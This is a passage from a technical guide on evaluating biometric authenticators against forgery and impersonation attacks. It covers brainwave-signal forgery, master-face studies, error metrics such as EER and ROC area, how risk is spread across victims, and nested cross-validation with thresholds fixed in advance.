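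| At rest, eyes closed | COG-BCI | 84.2% | 78.8% | −5.4 | 82.4% |
| Imagined movement | Cho | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 | 1.6% |
| Imagined movement | Lee | 7.4% | 5.4% | −2.0 | 11.4% |

The attack added nothing to the resting-state results. The zero-effort column shows that the system already accepted more than 80% of unaltered recordings from other people, and an attacker would do slightly better by leaving the recording alone. Without that column, the attack would seem very strong against people at rest and weak against people watching images. In a separate test, resting-state authenticators accepted recordings made during other tasks 46% of the time, again with no benefit from the attack. The authenticator is poor at telling people apart, and a defence that detected altered signals would not fix that.

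The negative lift doesn't mean that the system resists forgery. All eight distortions changed the recording, and some reduced acceptance to zero, so the attacker lost rounds while learning to avoid those. The attacker also earned a reward for small changes, but removing it changed the resting-state success rates by at most 2.5 points, too little to make any of the four lifts positive.

Averaging over the learning rounds probably also explains why the lift on flashed images is so small. On the Won data set, the most successful distortion worked 34% of the time, about 23 points above the zero-effort FAR, while the whole search averaged 16.2%, a lift of 5.1 points. An attacker who had already learned elsewhere which distortion to use could therefore gain much more than 5.1 points, though the 34% is probably somewhat too high because it is the best of eight results. The paper gives no uncertainty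 for the lifts either. On the Zhang data set, success rates had a standard deviation of 11.9 points across 15 people, which implies a standard error of about 3 points for the attack rate alone. A lift of 3.2 points could be chance unless people with higher attack rates also tend to have higher zero-effort rates.

Subtracting one rate from the other works only if both come from the same operating point, and the evaluator should check that point on new genuine samples. When Tapal and Bagley used a different classifier, Gaussian naive Bayes, the attack on the Zhang data set succeeded 0% of the time. But this classifier rejected 78.5% of genuine trials held back from enrolment, instead of the intended 10%, so the 0% is weak evidence that it resists forgery.

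### Master faces and overfitting

An attack can overfit, just as an authenticator can. If its builder adjusts it until it works on one group of people, it may exploit accidental features of that group that are absent in others. To test for this, evaluators can compare the attack's success on the people used to build it with its success on new people.

Master faces have received the most thorough tests of this kind. A master face is a single image meant to match many people, so an attacker can try it on an account without knowing what the owner looks like. It is an artificial hub, meaning an identity whose samples score highly against many others. Shmelkin and colleagues searched for master faces by generating realistic portraits with a neural network and keeping the images that matched the most people. They divided the 5,749 people in Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a public collection of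 photographs, into 4,038 for the search and 1,711 for the test.

The best single image for the face model Dlib matched 22.4% of the people used in the search and 21.6% of new people. The figures were 17.4% and 16.6% for FaceNet, and 17.5% and 17.6% for SphereFace. The attack therefore hardly overfitted to the people in the search. The paper's larger claim, that nine images together cover 44% to 64% of LFW, was not tested on new people, because the search for those nine images used all 5,749 people in the dataset.

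A year later, *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues, 2022) tested the images published by Shmelkin's group and another team on six newer face models and three data sets. At a threshold with a FAR of 0.1%, each image matched on average between 0.01% and 0.31% of people, and the scores looked like those of ordinary impostors. The upper figure is above the FAR, but this is unremarkable because a person counted as matched if any one of their photographs matched, and many people had several.

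*Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023) then reported high coverage again. Nazari, Branco and Jourdan randomly chose 2,500 people from LFW as targets and another 2,500 as unseen people. They built ten attack images using only the targets, and repeated the procedure five times. The attack first searches FaceNet's embedding space for ten points that lie close to many targets. For each point, it then alters a photograph to move its embedding towards that point.

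| Average of five repeats | Targeted people | Unseen people | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten points in the embedding space | 65.78% | 58.25% | 7.5 |
| Ten finished images | 60.22% | 56.90% | 3.3 |

The points overfit more than the images, probably because converting a point into an image loses some of the precise fit to the targets. For both, most of the attack's success carried over to unseen people. The five repeats are weaker evidence than five independent trials would be, because each used 5,000 of the 5,749 people in LFW, so any two groups of targets share more than 40% of their members on average. Nazari and colleagues also don't report the spread between the repeats.

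### Why the master-face results disagree

The studies differ mainly in whether the attacker built the images for the model under test. Shmelkin and colleagues and Nazari and colleagues used images built for that model. Terhörst and colleagues did not, and they point out that the original paper never claimed its images would work on other models. The images they tested also failed on LFW, which the attackers had used in the search, so new identities can't be the main reason for the failure, and the change of model is a likelier explanation.

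But the six models were also newer. Their designers trained them to keep different people further apart, so master faces might fail on them even when built specifically for them. *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (Friedlander, Shmelkin and Wolf, 2022) tested this by repeating the search for three of the six models. The best sets of nine images covered 6.4% to 8.6% of LFW at a FAR of about 0.1%, while nine ordinary faces would cover at most 0.9% on average. The attack was therefore much weaker than on the older models, but it still covered roughly seven to ten times as many people as ordinary faces would, at least among the people used in the search.

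Friedlander and colleagues also tested on new people, using a more ethnically varied collection, with 6,223 people for the search and 1,559 for the test. They set each model's threshold at its equal error rate, which makes the threshold far more lenient for the older models. The middle column below is nine times the FAR, the most that nine ordinary faces would cover on average.

| Face model | Approximate FAR | Nine ordinary faces, at most | Nine master faces, people in the search | Nine master faces, new people |
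|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dlib | 4% | 36% | 84.2% | 84.8% |
| FaceNet | 4% | 36% | 72.6% | 70.0% |
| SphereFace | 4% | 36% | 73.3% | 70.0% |
| MagFace | 0.4% | 3.6% | 22.6% | 14.7% |
| ElasticFace-Arc | 0.3% | 2.7% | 13.2% | 6.2% |
| ElasticFace-Cos | 0.3% | 2.7% | 14.9% | 6.9% |

Overfitting was slight on the older models but severe on the newer ones, where the attack lost between about a third and just over half of its coverage. Results on FaceNet, such as those of Nazari and colleagues, are therefore a poor guide to how well an attack on a modern model would work on new people. Even so, the master faces did at least twice as well as ordinary faces on every model. Some of the difference between old and new models may come from the data. The test collection and the newer models' training data both derive from MS-Celeb-1M, a large set of celebrity photographs, so those models may have learned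 to separate some of the people in the test.

Thresholds also affect the comparison. The claim that one image can match more than 20% of people comes from Dlib, which Shmelkin and colleagues ran at the developer's recommended threshold. The figure was about 17% for the two models they set to a FAR of 0.1%. Nazari and colleagues also aimed for a FAR of 0.1%, but they set the threshold using only 1,100 pairs of different people. That rate corresponds to about one false match among those pairs, so the true FAR could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to 0.5%. An error of that size could change the coverage considerably, but it couldn't by itself make ten ordinary faces match 57% of people.

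LFW also has an unusual mix of people. Only about 22% are women, and white men over 60 are the third most common group. Shmelkin and colleagues noticed that their master faces tended to look old, and suggested that older white men vary less in appearance, so one face can match many of them. In a population with fewer such men, the same image would probably match fewer people. Splitting LFW into targets and unseen people doesn't test this, because both halves have the same mix.

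Terhörst and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that master faces will become less effective as models improve. They assume an embedding space in which no two people match each other and calculate how many people could surround a single master face. An ideal master face could match 12.5% of everyone the space can hold in two dimensions, and 7.5% in three. They extrapolate from calculations in up to ten dimensions and conclude that the share becomes tiny in the 128 or 512 dimensions that real models use. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that no two people match, which implies a FAR of zero, and real systems are not that good. At the lenient thresholds in the table above, nine well-placed points in ElasticFace-Arc's 512-dimensional space covered 23% of people.

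In the most recent work, Paik and Hwang build images for the specific face recognition model that the target uses. They accept that earlier master faces did no better than ordinary impostors against unknown modern systems. Many companies rent face recognition from a provider such as Amazon and say so publicly, so an attacker can buy access to the same service. The attacker needs no photograph of the victim and no special access to the company's system. Against open-source models and systems based on Amazon's service, the attack raised the chance of getting in within 5 to 30 tries by a factor of 2.0 to 8.2 at a FAR of one in 10,000, and by 1.8 to 9.5 at one in 100,000.

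Even with these factors, the absolute risk remains small. At a FAR of one in 10,000, the most that NIST allows, 30 ordinary tries succeed about 0.3% of the time, and the attack could raise this to about 2.5% at most. At one in 100,000, it could raise the success rate from 0.03% to less than 0.3%. That may be tolerable for one person's account, but someone who could try the same images on 10,000 accounts might get into as many as 250 of them at the higher FAR, compared with about 30 using ordinary faces.

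## What to measure, and how risk differs between victims

One attack can have several success rates, depending on whether the evaluator counts attempts, victims or accounts across a whole service. Many papers report none of these rates and summarise the authenticator in a single number, usually accuracy, EER or the area under the ROC curve. All three can be good even when the system performs badly at the threshold its operator will use.

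### What single-number summaries leave out

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of genuine attempts that the system accepts against its FAR at every possible threshold. The area under the curve equals the probability that a random genuine attempt scores higher than a random impostor attempt. It is 1 for a perfect system and 0.5 for guessing.

The two invented systems below have identical summaries. Each system's scores are spread evenly over the range shown, and its accuracy is the best possible with equal numbers of genuine and impostor attempts.

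| | Genuine scores | Impostor scores | EER | ROC area | Best accuracy | FRR at a FAR of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.25 | 20% | 0.875 | 87.5% | 25% |
| System B | 0.75 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 20% | 0.875 | 87.5% | 96% |

To keep the FAR at 1%, system B needs a threshold of 0.99, which is above almost all of its genuine scores. The EER doesn't reflect this because, with evenly spread scores, it depends only on how far the two ranges overlap, and the overlap is 0.25 wide in both systems. In *Robust Performance Metrics for Authentication Systems*, Sugrim, Liu and colleagues (2019) built a series of artificial systems on this principle. The systems' ROC areas all lay between 0.84 and 0.88, although they behaved very differently at low FARs.

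Sugrim and colleagues found the same problem in real data. A signature system looked slightly better than a touchscreen system by EER (18.5% versus 19.8%). But at a FAR of 10%, the signature system accepted only 60% of genuine attempts, while the touchscreen system accepted 80%.

Accuracy also depends on the share of genuine attempts in the test, as the brainwave comparison showed. The accuracy of one of Sugrim and colleagues' artificial scoring functions rose from about 60% when half of the 2,000 samples were genuine to about 90% when only a tenth were.

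*Beyond ROC-AUC* (2026) objects to the ROC area as a headline figure because biometric systems rarely operate over the full range of FARs. The area also doesn't show whether a threshold chosen in advance still works. The ship-radio system of Abdul Razak and colleagues had an area of 0.956, but with the threshold from the enrolment session it would have wrongly rejected enrolled ships 20.9% of the time. A threshold refreshed from recent genuine traffic reduced this to 5.3%, but the system still accepted unknown ships 11.2% of the time. The EER has the same limitation. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) warns that a method with a low EER can have a high FAR at a threshold set in training to reject 1% of genuine users.

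### Score histograms and the case for the EER

Sugrim and colleagues reviewed 35 machine-learning authenticators published at leading venues between 2016 and 2018. Only 16 of the papers included an ROC curve, and 17 omitted the learning algorithm's settings. Twenty-three had unequal numbers of genuine and impostor samples, and seven compared systems directly by a single summary number.

They recommend reporting the ROC curve together with a histogram they call the frequency count of scores. It plots genuine and impostor scores separately, in bins of equal width, as raw counts instead of percentages. This shows whether impostor samples dominate the test and how far the two groups overlap. It also shows how many attempts score close to the threshold, and therefore how much a small change in the threshold would alter the error rates.

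Histograms can mislead too. In the same paper, a typing system accepted more genuine attempts than the signature system at a FAR of 10%, but Sugrim and colleagues judged the signature system superior because its scores overlapped less in the histograms. An operator with a fixed limit on the FAR should use the first comparison. The overlap between two whole ranges also depends on the most extreme scores, so a single odd sample can widen it considerably.

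Sugrim and colleagues still advise reporting the EER, so that readers can compare a system with earlier work. *Out of a hundred trials, how many errors* (2021), a tutorial on speaker recognition, gives a mathematical reason to keep it. Suppose impostors make a proportion π of all login attempts. At the EER threshold, the overall share of wrong decisions is

π × EER + (1 − π) × EER = EER

whatever the value of π. An operator who knows π and picks the best threshold for it can do no worse, so the EER is approximately an upper limit on the error of a well-tuned system. *t-EER* (2023) describes it equivalently as the total error under the worst possible mix of genuine and impostor attempts. That makes it a reasonable figure for choosing between models when nobody yet knows where they will be used.

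But total error counts admitting an impostor and rejecting the owner as equally bad. If one login in 1,000 comes from an impostor, a system that accepts everyone has a total error of only 0.1%. *Verification and Identification in ECG biometric on large-scale* (2026) describes the EER as useful for quick comparisons under the same protocol. It describes the share of genuine attempts accepted at a fixed FAR as often more informative than accuracy and, in many cases, more useful than the ROC area.

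Both brainwave studies by Fallahi and colleagues report the EER, along with the FRR at FARs of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. Such low rates are hard to measure in small studies. *Multimodal User Authentication via Keystroke-Triggered Fusion of Glove-Based Finger Pressure* had no threshold with a FAR of exactly 0.1%, so it estimated the FRR there by linear interpolation between the nearest thresholds on either side. None of these figures covers deliberate attacks.

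### The same average with different victims

An average success rate can hide who is at risk, as the example of fifty users in the first section showed. Two more invented systems each have 20 victims and an average attack success rate of 5%. In the even system, every attempt against every victim has an independent 5% chance of success. In the concentrated system, the attack always works against one victim and never against the other 19.

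| Measure | Even system | Concentrated system |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | 5% | 5% |
| Success per victim within five tries | 23% | 5% |
| Success against at least one of the 20, one try each | 64% | 100% |
| Success against at least one of the 20, five tries each | 99.4% | 100% |
| Passing three checks in a row as a random victim | 0.01% | 5% |

The second row applies the earlier formula for repeated tries, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵇ, to the attack's success rate *p* against each victim, with *b* = 5 tries, then averages the results. The chance of breaking into at least one account is 1 minus the product of (1 − *p*)ᵇ over all victims. Both formulas assume that the tries are independent, which is often false, so the evaluator should run the attack with its full budget and count the victims it defeats.

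The success rate per victim measures the average risk to users. The chance of defeating at least one victim matters more to a company if an intruder could enter its network through any one employee's account. This chance rises with the number of accounts, so the claim has to include that number.

Which system is safer depends on what the attacker needs. At a login screen one success is enough, so an attacker with several tries at a random account does better against the even system. Continuous authentication instead keeps checking the user throughout a session. In that setting, the even system would almost certainly catch an intruder within a few checks, but the concentrated system would never detect one on the one vulnerable account.

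### Systematic errors and the Gini coefficient

*Evaluating behavioral biometrics for continuous authentication*, a 2017 conference paper, calls errors that keep affecting the same people systematic errors and measures them in 16 data sets of eye movements, walking, touchscreen swipes and mouse movements. Eberz's doctoral thesis, *Security Analysis of Behavioural Biometrics for Continuous Authentication* (2018), gives a longer account of the study. Eberz also reviewed 25 published systems and found that only two papers reported the error rate for every pair of user and attacker.

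The study proposes the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality usually applied to incomes. For *n* victims with success rates *x*₁ to *xₙ* and an average of *x̄*, it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*| / (2*n*²*x̄*)

This is the average difference between two victims' rates, divided by twice the average rate. In the even system every difference is zero, so G = 0. In the concentrated system, one victim's rate differs by 1 from each of the other 19. The double sum counts each of these 19 pairs twice, so it comes to 38. The denominator is 2 × 20² × 0.05 = 40, so G = 38/40 = 0.95, the highest value possible with 20 victims.

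According to the paper, a useful feature can make a system less secure. Pupil diameter is one of the best features for recognising people by their eye movements. Because it stays fairly constant, it separates most people well but repeatedly confuses those with pupils of similar size. Adding it lowered the average error but concentrated the remaining errors. The table shows this result with three others from the thesis, where the coefficients appear to be calculated with each pair of user and attacker treated separately.

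| Data set | EER | Gini coefficient of the FAR | Highest FAR for any pair | Pairs always accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye movements while reading | 1.2% | 0.95 | 21% | 0% |
| Touchscreen, across sessions | 3.0% | 0.75 | 40% | 0% |
| Eye movements, one session, with pupil diameter | 6.9% | 0.92 | 100% | 2% |
| Eye movements, one session, without pupil diameter | 19.8% | 0.77 | 100% | 9% |
| Walking, second data set | 28.4% | 0.59 | 100% | 12% |

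The last column casts doubt on the claim about security. Removing pupil diameter spread the errors more evenly, as the lower Gini coefficient shows, but raised the share of attackers whom the system always accepted from 2% to 9%. In the other two sets of recordings with and without this feature, the share rose from 2% to 3% and from 1% to 5%.

The Gini coefficient describes how errors are distributed, not how many there are. For example, the walking data set has the lowest coefficient in the table but the most attackers who always got in. The coefficient is therefore unsuitable for ranking systems on its own, and Eberz recommends reporting it alongside the average error.

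*SoK* has the same problem with Wi-Fi signals from 20 people. It treats a high coefficient as a sign of security holes for particular users. Its support vector machine had a FAR of 0.03% and a coefficient of 0.61, while naive Bayes had a FAR of 1.92% and a coefficient of 0.39. If all the support vector machine's false accepts fell on one person, that person's FAR would be about 20 × 0.03%, or 0.6%, which is less than a third of the average person's FAR under naive Bayes.

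Chance can also produce a high coefficient. If attacks on each of 20 victims have a true success rate of 5% and the evaluator makes 20 tries against each, the measured coefficient will average about 0.5, even though the victims are equally vulnerable. With 1,000 tries each, the average falls to about 0.07.

Sugrim and colleagues criticise a different measure also called the Gini coefficient. They define it as twice the ROC area minus 1, which doesn't measure differences between victims, so their objection doesn't settle whether Eberz's version is useful.

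Eberz argues that having false rejects concentrated among a few users may even be an advantage, because the operator can give those users another way to log in.

### Hubs and the biometric zoo

A high success rate for one pair can arise because the victim is easy to impersonate, because the attacker resembles many people, or because these two people happen to be alike. Doddington, Liggett and colleagues (1998), in *Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves*, gave names to the types of people involved, which researchers now call the biometric menagerie or zoo:

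- **Sheep** are ordinary users, whom the system recognises well.
- **Goats** are users whom it often fails to recognise.
- **Lambs** are easy for other people to impersonate.
- **Wolves** are people whose own samples often pass as someone else's. This report calls them hubs.

Doddington and colleagues looked for these types in a 1998 evaluation of telephone speaker recognition. They used only women's voices and one type of microphone, to reduce differences that had nothing to do with the speaker. For the system they studied, they found statistically significant differences between speakers as goats, as lambs and as wolves. Lambs were only slightly more likely than others to be wolves, with a correlation of about 0.26. They thought it more likely that people have each tendency to a greater or lesser degree than that the types are distinct groups.

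They also reported that the most goat-like quarter of speakers accounted for 75% of false rejects. This is weak evidence of how concentrated errors usually are, because a 1% false reject rate over 535 genuine trials suggests only about five errors, and the speakers were ranked using the same scores that produced those errors. An earlier result cited in the paper shows more clearly why the choice of people matters. With the false reject rate held constant, different random selections of speakers changed the false accept rate by a factor of nine.

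The table of victims and batches from the fixed-victim design helps separate the possible causes. A victim with a high average over all batches behaves like a lamb. A batch with a high average over all victims may contain a hub, though other features of the batch could also explain the high average. If only one combination stands out, as with victim D and batch 2 earlier, someone in the batch may resemble that victim.

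The operator can protect a lamb by requiring a second form of authentication on that account. Protecting one account does little against a hub, who endangers many accounts and may be unknown to the operator.

### Averaging over samples or over people

An evaluator can pool all attempts into one rate or calculate a rate for each victim and average those. The results can differ greatly when some victims contribute more data than others. Suppose nine of 900 attacks on one victim succeed, and 41 of 100 on another. The pooled rate is 50/1,000, or 5%, but the average of the two victims' rates, 1% and 41%, is 21%.

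The pooled rate weights every attempt equally, so it estimates the share of attacks that would succeed if attackers targeted these victims in the same proportions as in the evaluation. A claim about the risk to a typical user should weight each victim equally. For this reason, Abdul Razak and colleagues count each ship once, however often it transmits.

Comparing every recording with every other can unintentionally weight people unequally. Someone with ten recordings contributes 45 genuine pairs, while someone with two contributes one. If the evaluator pools those pairs, the first person has 45 times as much influence on the FRR.

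Weighting victims equally doesn't make a small sample of attempts more reliable. With only two attempts against a victim, the measured success rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The evaluator should make the same number of attempts against every victim where possible, and report the number for each victim where it differs.

### Reporting the spread between victims

Alongside the average, an evaluator should report the median victim's success rate and a high quantile, such as the 90th percentile (the rate that about nine in ten victims do not exceed). Both are 5% in the even system but 0% in the concentrated system, because the single vulnerable victim lies beyond the 90th percentile. The evaluator should therefore also report how many victims the attack defeated within its budget, and preferably plot every victim's rate. A plot of 30 victims needs only 30 points, whereas a table of every user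 against every other would need 870 entries.

The rate for the worst observed victim is a useful warning but a noisy statistic. Suppose 30 victims all have a true success rate of 5% and the evaluator makes 20 tries against each. The worst victim will usually have a measured rate of 15% or 20% by chance. With 300 such victims, the worst rate will usually be 20% or 25%, although each victim's true rate is still 5%. Eberz also rejects the maximum FAR as a way to compare systems, because a larger data set is more likely to include two very similar people.

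To check whether the victims with the worst results really are more vulnerable, the evaluator can attack them again and report both sets of results. A repeat attack can't reveal vulnerable people who were never in the test. If one user in twenty is completely exposed, a random sample of 30 victims will include none of them about 21% of the time.

An invented summary of such a test might read as follows.

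> We made 20 tries against each of 30 victims at a threshold fixed in advance. The attack defeated five victims within five tries. The median success rate was 0% and the 90th percentile was 15%. The rate for the most vulnerable victim was 30% (6 of 20), which fell to 10% (2 of 20) when we repeated the attack with new tries.

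## Nested validation and the choice of threshold

The version of an authenticator with the lowest error out of many tends to look less accurate in a second test, because part of its advantage is luck that doesn't carry over to new people. The resulting error in the accuracy estimate is called selection bias. Similarly, the victim with the highest attack rate tends to look less vulnerable when tested again.

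### The best of many equal settings

Suppose a researcher compares several settings of an authenticator, such as different network sizes, and every setting has a true EER of 10%. A test on the validation identities measures each EER with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, and the researcher reports the lowest measured EER. The table gives the average of that lowest EER, assuming the measurement errors follow a normal distribution.

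| Settings compared | Lowest EER, unrelated errors | Lowest EER, 80% of error variance shared | EER on new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 8.3% | 9.2% | 10.0% |
| 20 | 7.2% | 8.7% | 10.0% |
| 100 | 6.2% | 8.3% | 10.0% |

The column with shared errors is more realistic, because an easy group of validation identities lowers the measured error of every setting. Luck that all the settings share doesn't affect which one is selected. A larger group also reduces the bias, since quadrupling the number of people roughly halves the standard error.

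Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, give a simple formula for the probability that the lowest of several measured errors falls below the true error. If *K* settings are equally good, and their measurements are independent and as likely to fall below the true error as above it, the probability is 1 − (½)ᴷ. With five settings, it is about 97%.

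Tuning an attack on the test data biases the results in the opposite direction, by overstating the attack's success rate. If 20 attack settings each have a true success rate of 10% and the same standard error, an evaluator who tries them all on the victims and reports the best will find a success rate of up to 12.8% on average. A study that tunes both the authenticator and the attack on the test data therefore has two errors in opposite directions, and nobody can tell which is larger.

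### Selection bias in experiments

Varma and Simon measured the bias on at least 1,000 artificial data sets, each with 40 samples in two equal classes and 6,000 random features unrelated to the class. Any classifier will be wrong half the time on such data. For each data set, they tried many values of one setting of a simple classifier, estimated the error for each value by ten-fold cross-validation, and kept the lowest estimate. These lowest estimates averaged 37.8%, and 18.5% of them were below 30%. The tuned classifiers had an average error of 50% on 20,000 new samples.

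Varma and Simon then left out one sample, tuned and trained the classifier on the other 39, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every sample. The average error was now 54.2%. They attribute the excess over 50% to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but on random data the size of the training set can't change the true error. A more likely cause is that removing one sample from a balanced set leaves its class one sample smaller than the other, which can bias the classifier towards the larger class.

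The bias is usually smaller when the data contain a real signal. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) tested a classifier with two settings on thirteen standard data sets. Choosing the settings once on all the data before cross-validating gave a lower estimated error on all thirteen than choosing them again within each fold. The difference ranged from 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points. Even the small differences can matter, because many were as large as the typical gap between competing methods.

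Selection bias can also change which method appears to win. Cawley and Talbot compared three classifiers that performed almost equally well in a fair test, with average ranks of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1. When they chose one classifier's settings partly on data that reappeared in the tests, it ranked significantly better than the other two, at 1.2 against 2.4 for the others. Giving every classifier the same advantage didn't make the comparison fair, because on five of the thirteen data sets the favoured classifier gained significantly more from it than one of its rivals did.

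### Nested cross-validation by identity

Nested cross-validation removes this bias by placing one cross-validation inside another. It uses the inner loop for every choice and the outer loop to measure the result on people whose data played no part in those choices. The idea predates its name. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* points out that Varma and Simon's procedure is the same as one Stone had described earlier.

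For an authenticator and an attack tested on 200 people, the procedure could run as follows.

1. Divide the people into five groups of 40, keeping all of each person's recordings together.
2. Set one group aside for the test. The other 160 people are the development identities.
3. Divide the development identities into four groups of 40. Train each candidate version of the authenticator on three groups and measure its error on the fourth, until every group has had its turn. The candidates differ in their features, model settings and stopping points.
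4. Keep the version with the lowest average error.
5. Set the threshold using the scores that this version gave to people outside its training groups.
6. With the authenticator and threshold fixed, choose the attack settings, using development identities as stand-in victims.
7. Rebuild the authenticator and the attack on the development identities with the chosen settings. Run the genuine logins, zero-effort attempts and attacks on the test group once, and record the results.
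8. Repeat steps 2 to 7 with each of the other four groups as the test group.

The five rounds may produce five different settings. The evaluator should keep them, because replacing them all with the setting that did best in the tests would bring back the selection bias. *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (2017) explains nesting as ordinary cross-validation of a training procedure that includes the tuning.

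If each user has a separate classifier, the evaluator must train each test user's classifier on that user's enrolment samples, using settings already chosen on other people. The evaluator must also keep the test impostors' data out of training. If the attacker in the threat model has none of the defender's data, the evaluator must also divide the development identities between attacker and defender.

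The network retrained on 160 people in step 7 may produce slightly higher or lower scores than one trained on 120, so the threshold from step 5 may no longer give the intended error rate. To avoid this, the evaluator can keep one development group out of the retraining and set the final threshold on that group. The authenticator then learns from fewer people, but the threshold is set using the same model that is tested.

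### What belongs in the inner loop

Any choice that depends on the data belongs in the inner loop, even one that a researcher might regard as preparation. In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) illustrate this for feature selection with an invented example of 60 randomly labelled samples and 10,000 meaningless features. A researcher who picks the features that best match all 60 labels, and then cross-validates only the classifier, gets an accuracy of 93.3%. Picking the features again within each training set lowers the accuracy to 51.7%, about what guessing would achieve.

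The stopping point is easier to overlook. A network trained for 100 rounds is in effect 100 candidate models, and training usually stops when the error on some held-out group stops falling. If that group is also the test group, the reported error is the lowest of many. Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100,000 models to recognise movements and diagnose diseases from brainwave data. In *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning*, they note that researchers in this field often use the test group to decide when to stop, and conclude that tests without nesting favour larger models, which overfit to the validation data. A researcher choosing an architecture for a brainwave authenticator could favour a larger model for the same reason.

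The inner folds also have to keep each person's recordings together. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a study of how language models represent whether an answer is correct, kept related samples together in its outer folds but used ordinary stratified folds for the inner loop. Such a leak doesn't inflate the final result, because the outer test is still clean, but it may lead the inner loop to select a setting that recognises familiar people well and works poorly on strangers. The radio study that validated its networks on familiar transmitters had a similar problem.

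### Tuning the attack without the victims

The order of steps 4 and 6 matters because a fair attack has to be tuned against the finished defence. A defender who wants to choose the version that best resists attack has to tune a separate attack for each candidate. With 30 versions of the authenticator, 20 attack settings, five outer rounds and four inner ones, this requires building 12,000 attacks. Tuning the attack only against the chosen version requires 400.

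Tuning can also give the attacker more knowledge than the claim allows. Suppose the claim describes an attacker with data from 20 people, but the evaluator chose the attack settings by trying them on 40 stand-in victims. The attack then draws on data from 60 people. The evaluator can either include the extra 40 in the claim or tune within each batch of 20, much as an attacker would have to. To tune within a batch, the evaluator builds the attack from 15 people, tries the settings on the other five, and rebuilds the attack from all 20. The attacker also needs a system on which to try the settings, such as a surrogate or accounts registered for the purpose, and the threat model has to allow for it.

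When the victims are fixed, the evaluator makes all choices on validation identities and separate tuning batches, then freezes the settings before running any test batch against the victims. If the evaluator sees the results, improves the attack and runs it again on the same victims, those victims have become validation identities, unless the threat model also gives the attacker that feedback.

### Nested validation or one locked test set

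The simpler alternative is a locked test set. The evaluator makes every choice on the development identities, then opens the test set once. This amounts to a single round of the outer loop, so it costs much less. Baygin and colleagues give the number of models to train in nested cross-validation as

outer groups × (inner groups × candidate settings + 1)

Five settings with four possible values each make 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations. With ten outer groups and five inner groups, the evaluator has to train 51,210 models, compared with 5,121 for a locked test with the same inner search. Trying 100 random combinations instead of all 1,024 reduces the nested total to 5,010, though it may miss a good combination.

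The two methods also estimate different things. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* explains that a cross-validated error describes the procedure for building a model, not any specific model. The nested test of 200 people produces five authenticators, each with its own threshold, and the developer may ship none of them. A locked test measures the system that the developer will ship, but on only 40 of the 200 people. It therefore suits a claim about a finished product, particularly if the developer can recruit many new people to test. Nesting suits a claim about a method when people are scarce, because everyone is tested once.

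A test set stays locked only if the team accepts the first result from it. A team that tests ten successive versions on the same 40 people and publishes the best result has used the test set for tuning.

Nesting also has a statistical drawback. *RobustModelMaker* (2026), which describes software for scientific data, cites evidence that nested estimates vary more than ordinary ones, and that the bias they remove is worst in studies with up to a few hundred samples. Many authentication studies are that small when samples are counted by people instead of recordings.

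### When nesting matters little

Wainer and Cawley (2021), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, asked whether someone who only wants a good classifier needs nested cross-validation. For each of 115 data sets, they chose the best of 12 types of classifier twice, once with nested cross-validation and once with a single cross-validation used for both tuning and comparison. The two methods picked the same type 62% of the time. When they disagreed, the choices usually performed almost equally well on new data, and the typical difference was smaller than the error in predicting a classifier's future accuracy.

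This result gives little support to skipping the outer loop in a security test. Wainer and Cawley restrict it to people choosing a classifier for their own use, and exclude researchers who want to show that one method is better than another. Gradient boosting ranked first overall with a single cross-validation, but random forests ranked first with nesting. A security claim also depends on the error rate itself, which the single cross-validation understates even when it picks the right classifier. Wainer and Cawley tested classifiers with only one to three settings each, and are less confident about methods with many more, such as deep networks.

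*The Confidence Manifold* also reports that nesting made almost no difference. The area under the ROC curve was 0.905 with nesting and 0.910 without on one model, and 0.788 and 0.761 on another. But the version without nesting used one fixed setting instead of searching for the best, so the comparison is a weak test for selection bias.

Baygin and colleagues see little value in nesting when the developer has already frozen every choice and has a large, representative and untouched test set. An inner loop would have nothing left to select.

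### A threshold chosen with the answers

The threshold is a setting like any other, but many evaluations implicitly choose it using the test data. Finding the EER threshold on the test scores requires labels showing which attempts were genuine, and those labels aren't available when the authenticator is in use.

The difference is small if the test data resemble the validation data, but it can be large if the scores shift. In the invented example below, genuine scores average 0.80 and impostor scores 0.60 among the validation identities. Both have a standard deviation of 0.05, so the evaluator freezes the threshold halfway between the two means, at 0.70.

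| Scores in the test | EER | FRR at the frozen threshold | FAR at the frozen threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in validation | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Genuine scores fall by 0.05 | 6.7% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| Impostor scores rise by 0.05 | 6.7% | 2.3% | 15.9% |

The EER is 6.7% after either shift because the evaluator moves the threshold to fit the new scores. With the frozen threshold, the authenticator rejects the owner one time in six after one shift and accepts strangers at the same rate after the other. An attack success rate measured "at the EER threshold" has the same weakness.

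A security claim should give the FRR, the FAR and the attack success rate at a threshold fixed before the test. Instead of fixing the threshold itself, the evaluator may fix a rule for setting it, such as "reset the threshold every week to reject 5% of recent accepted logins", if the rule uses only information the operator would have.

### One threshold for everyone or one for each user

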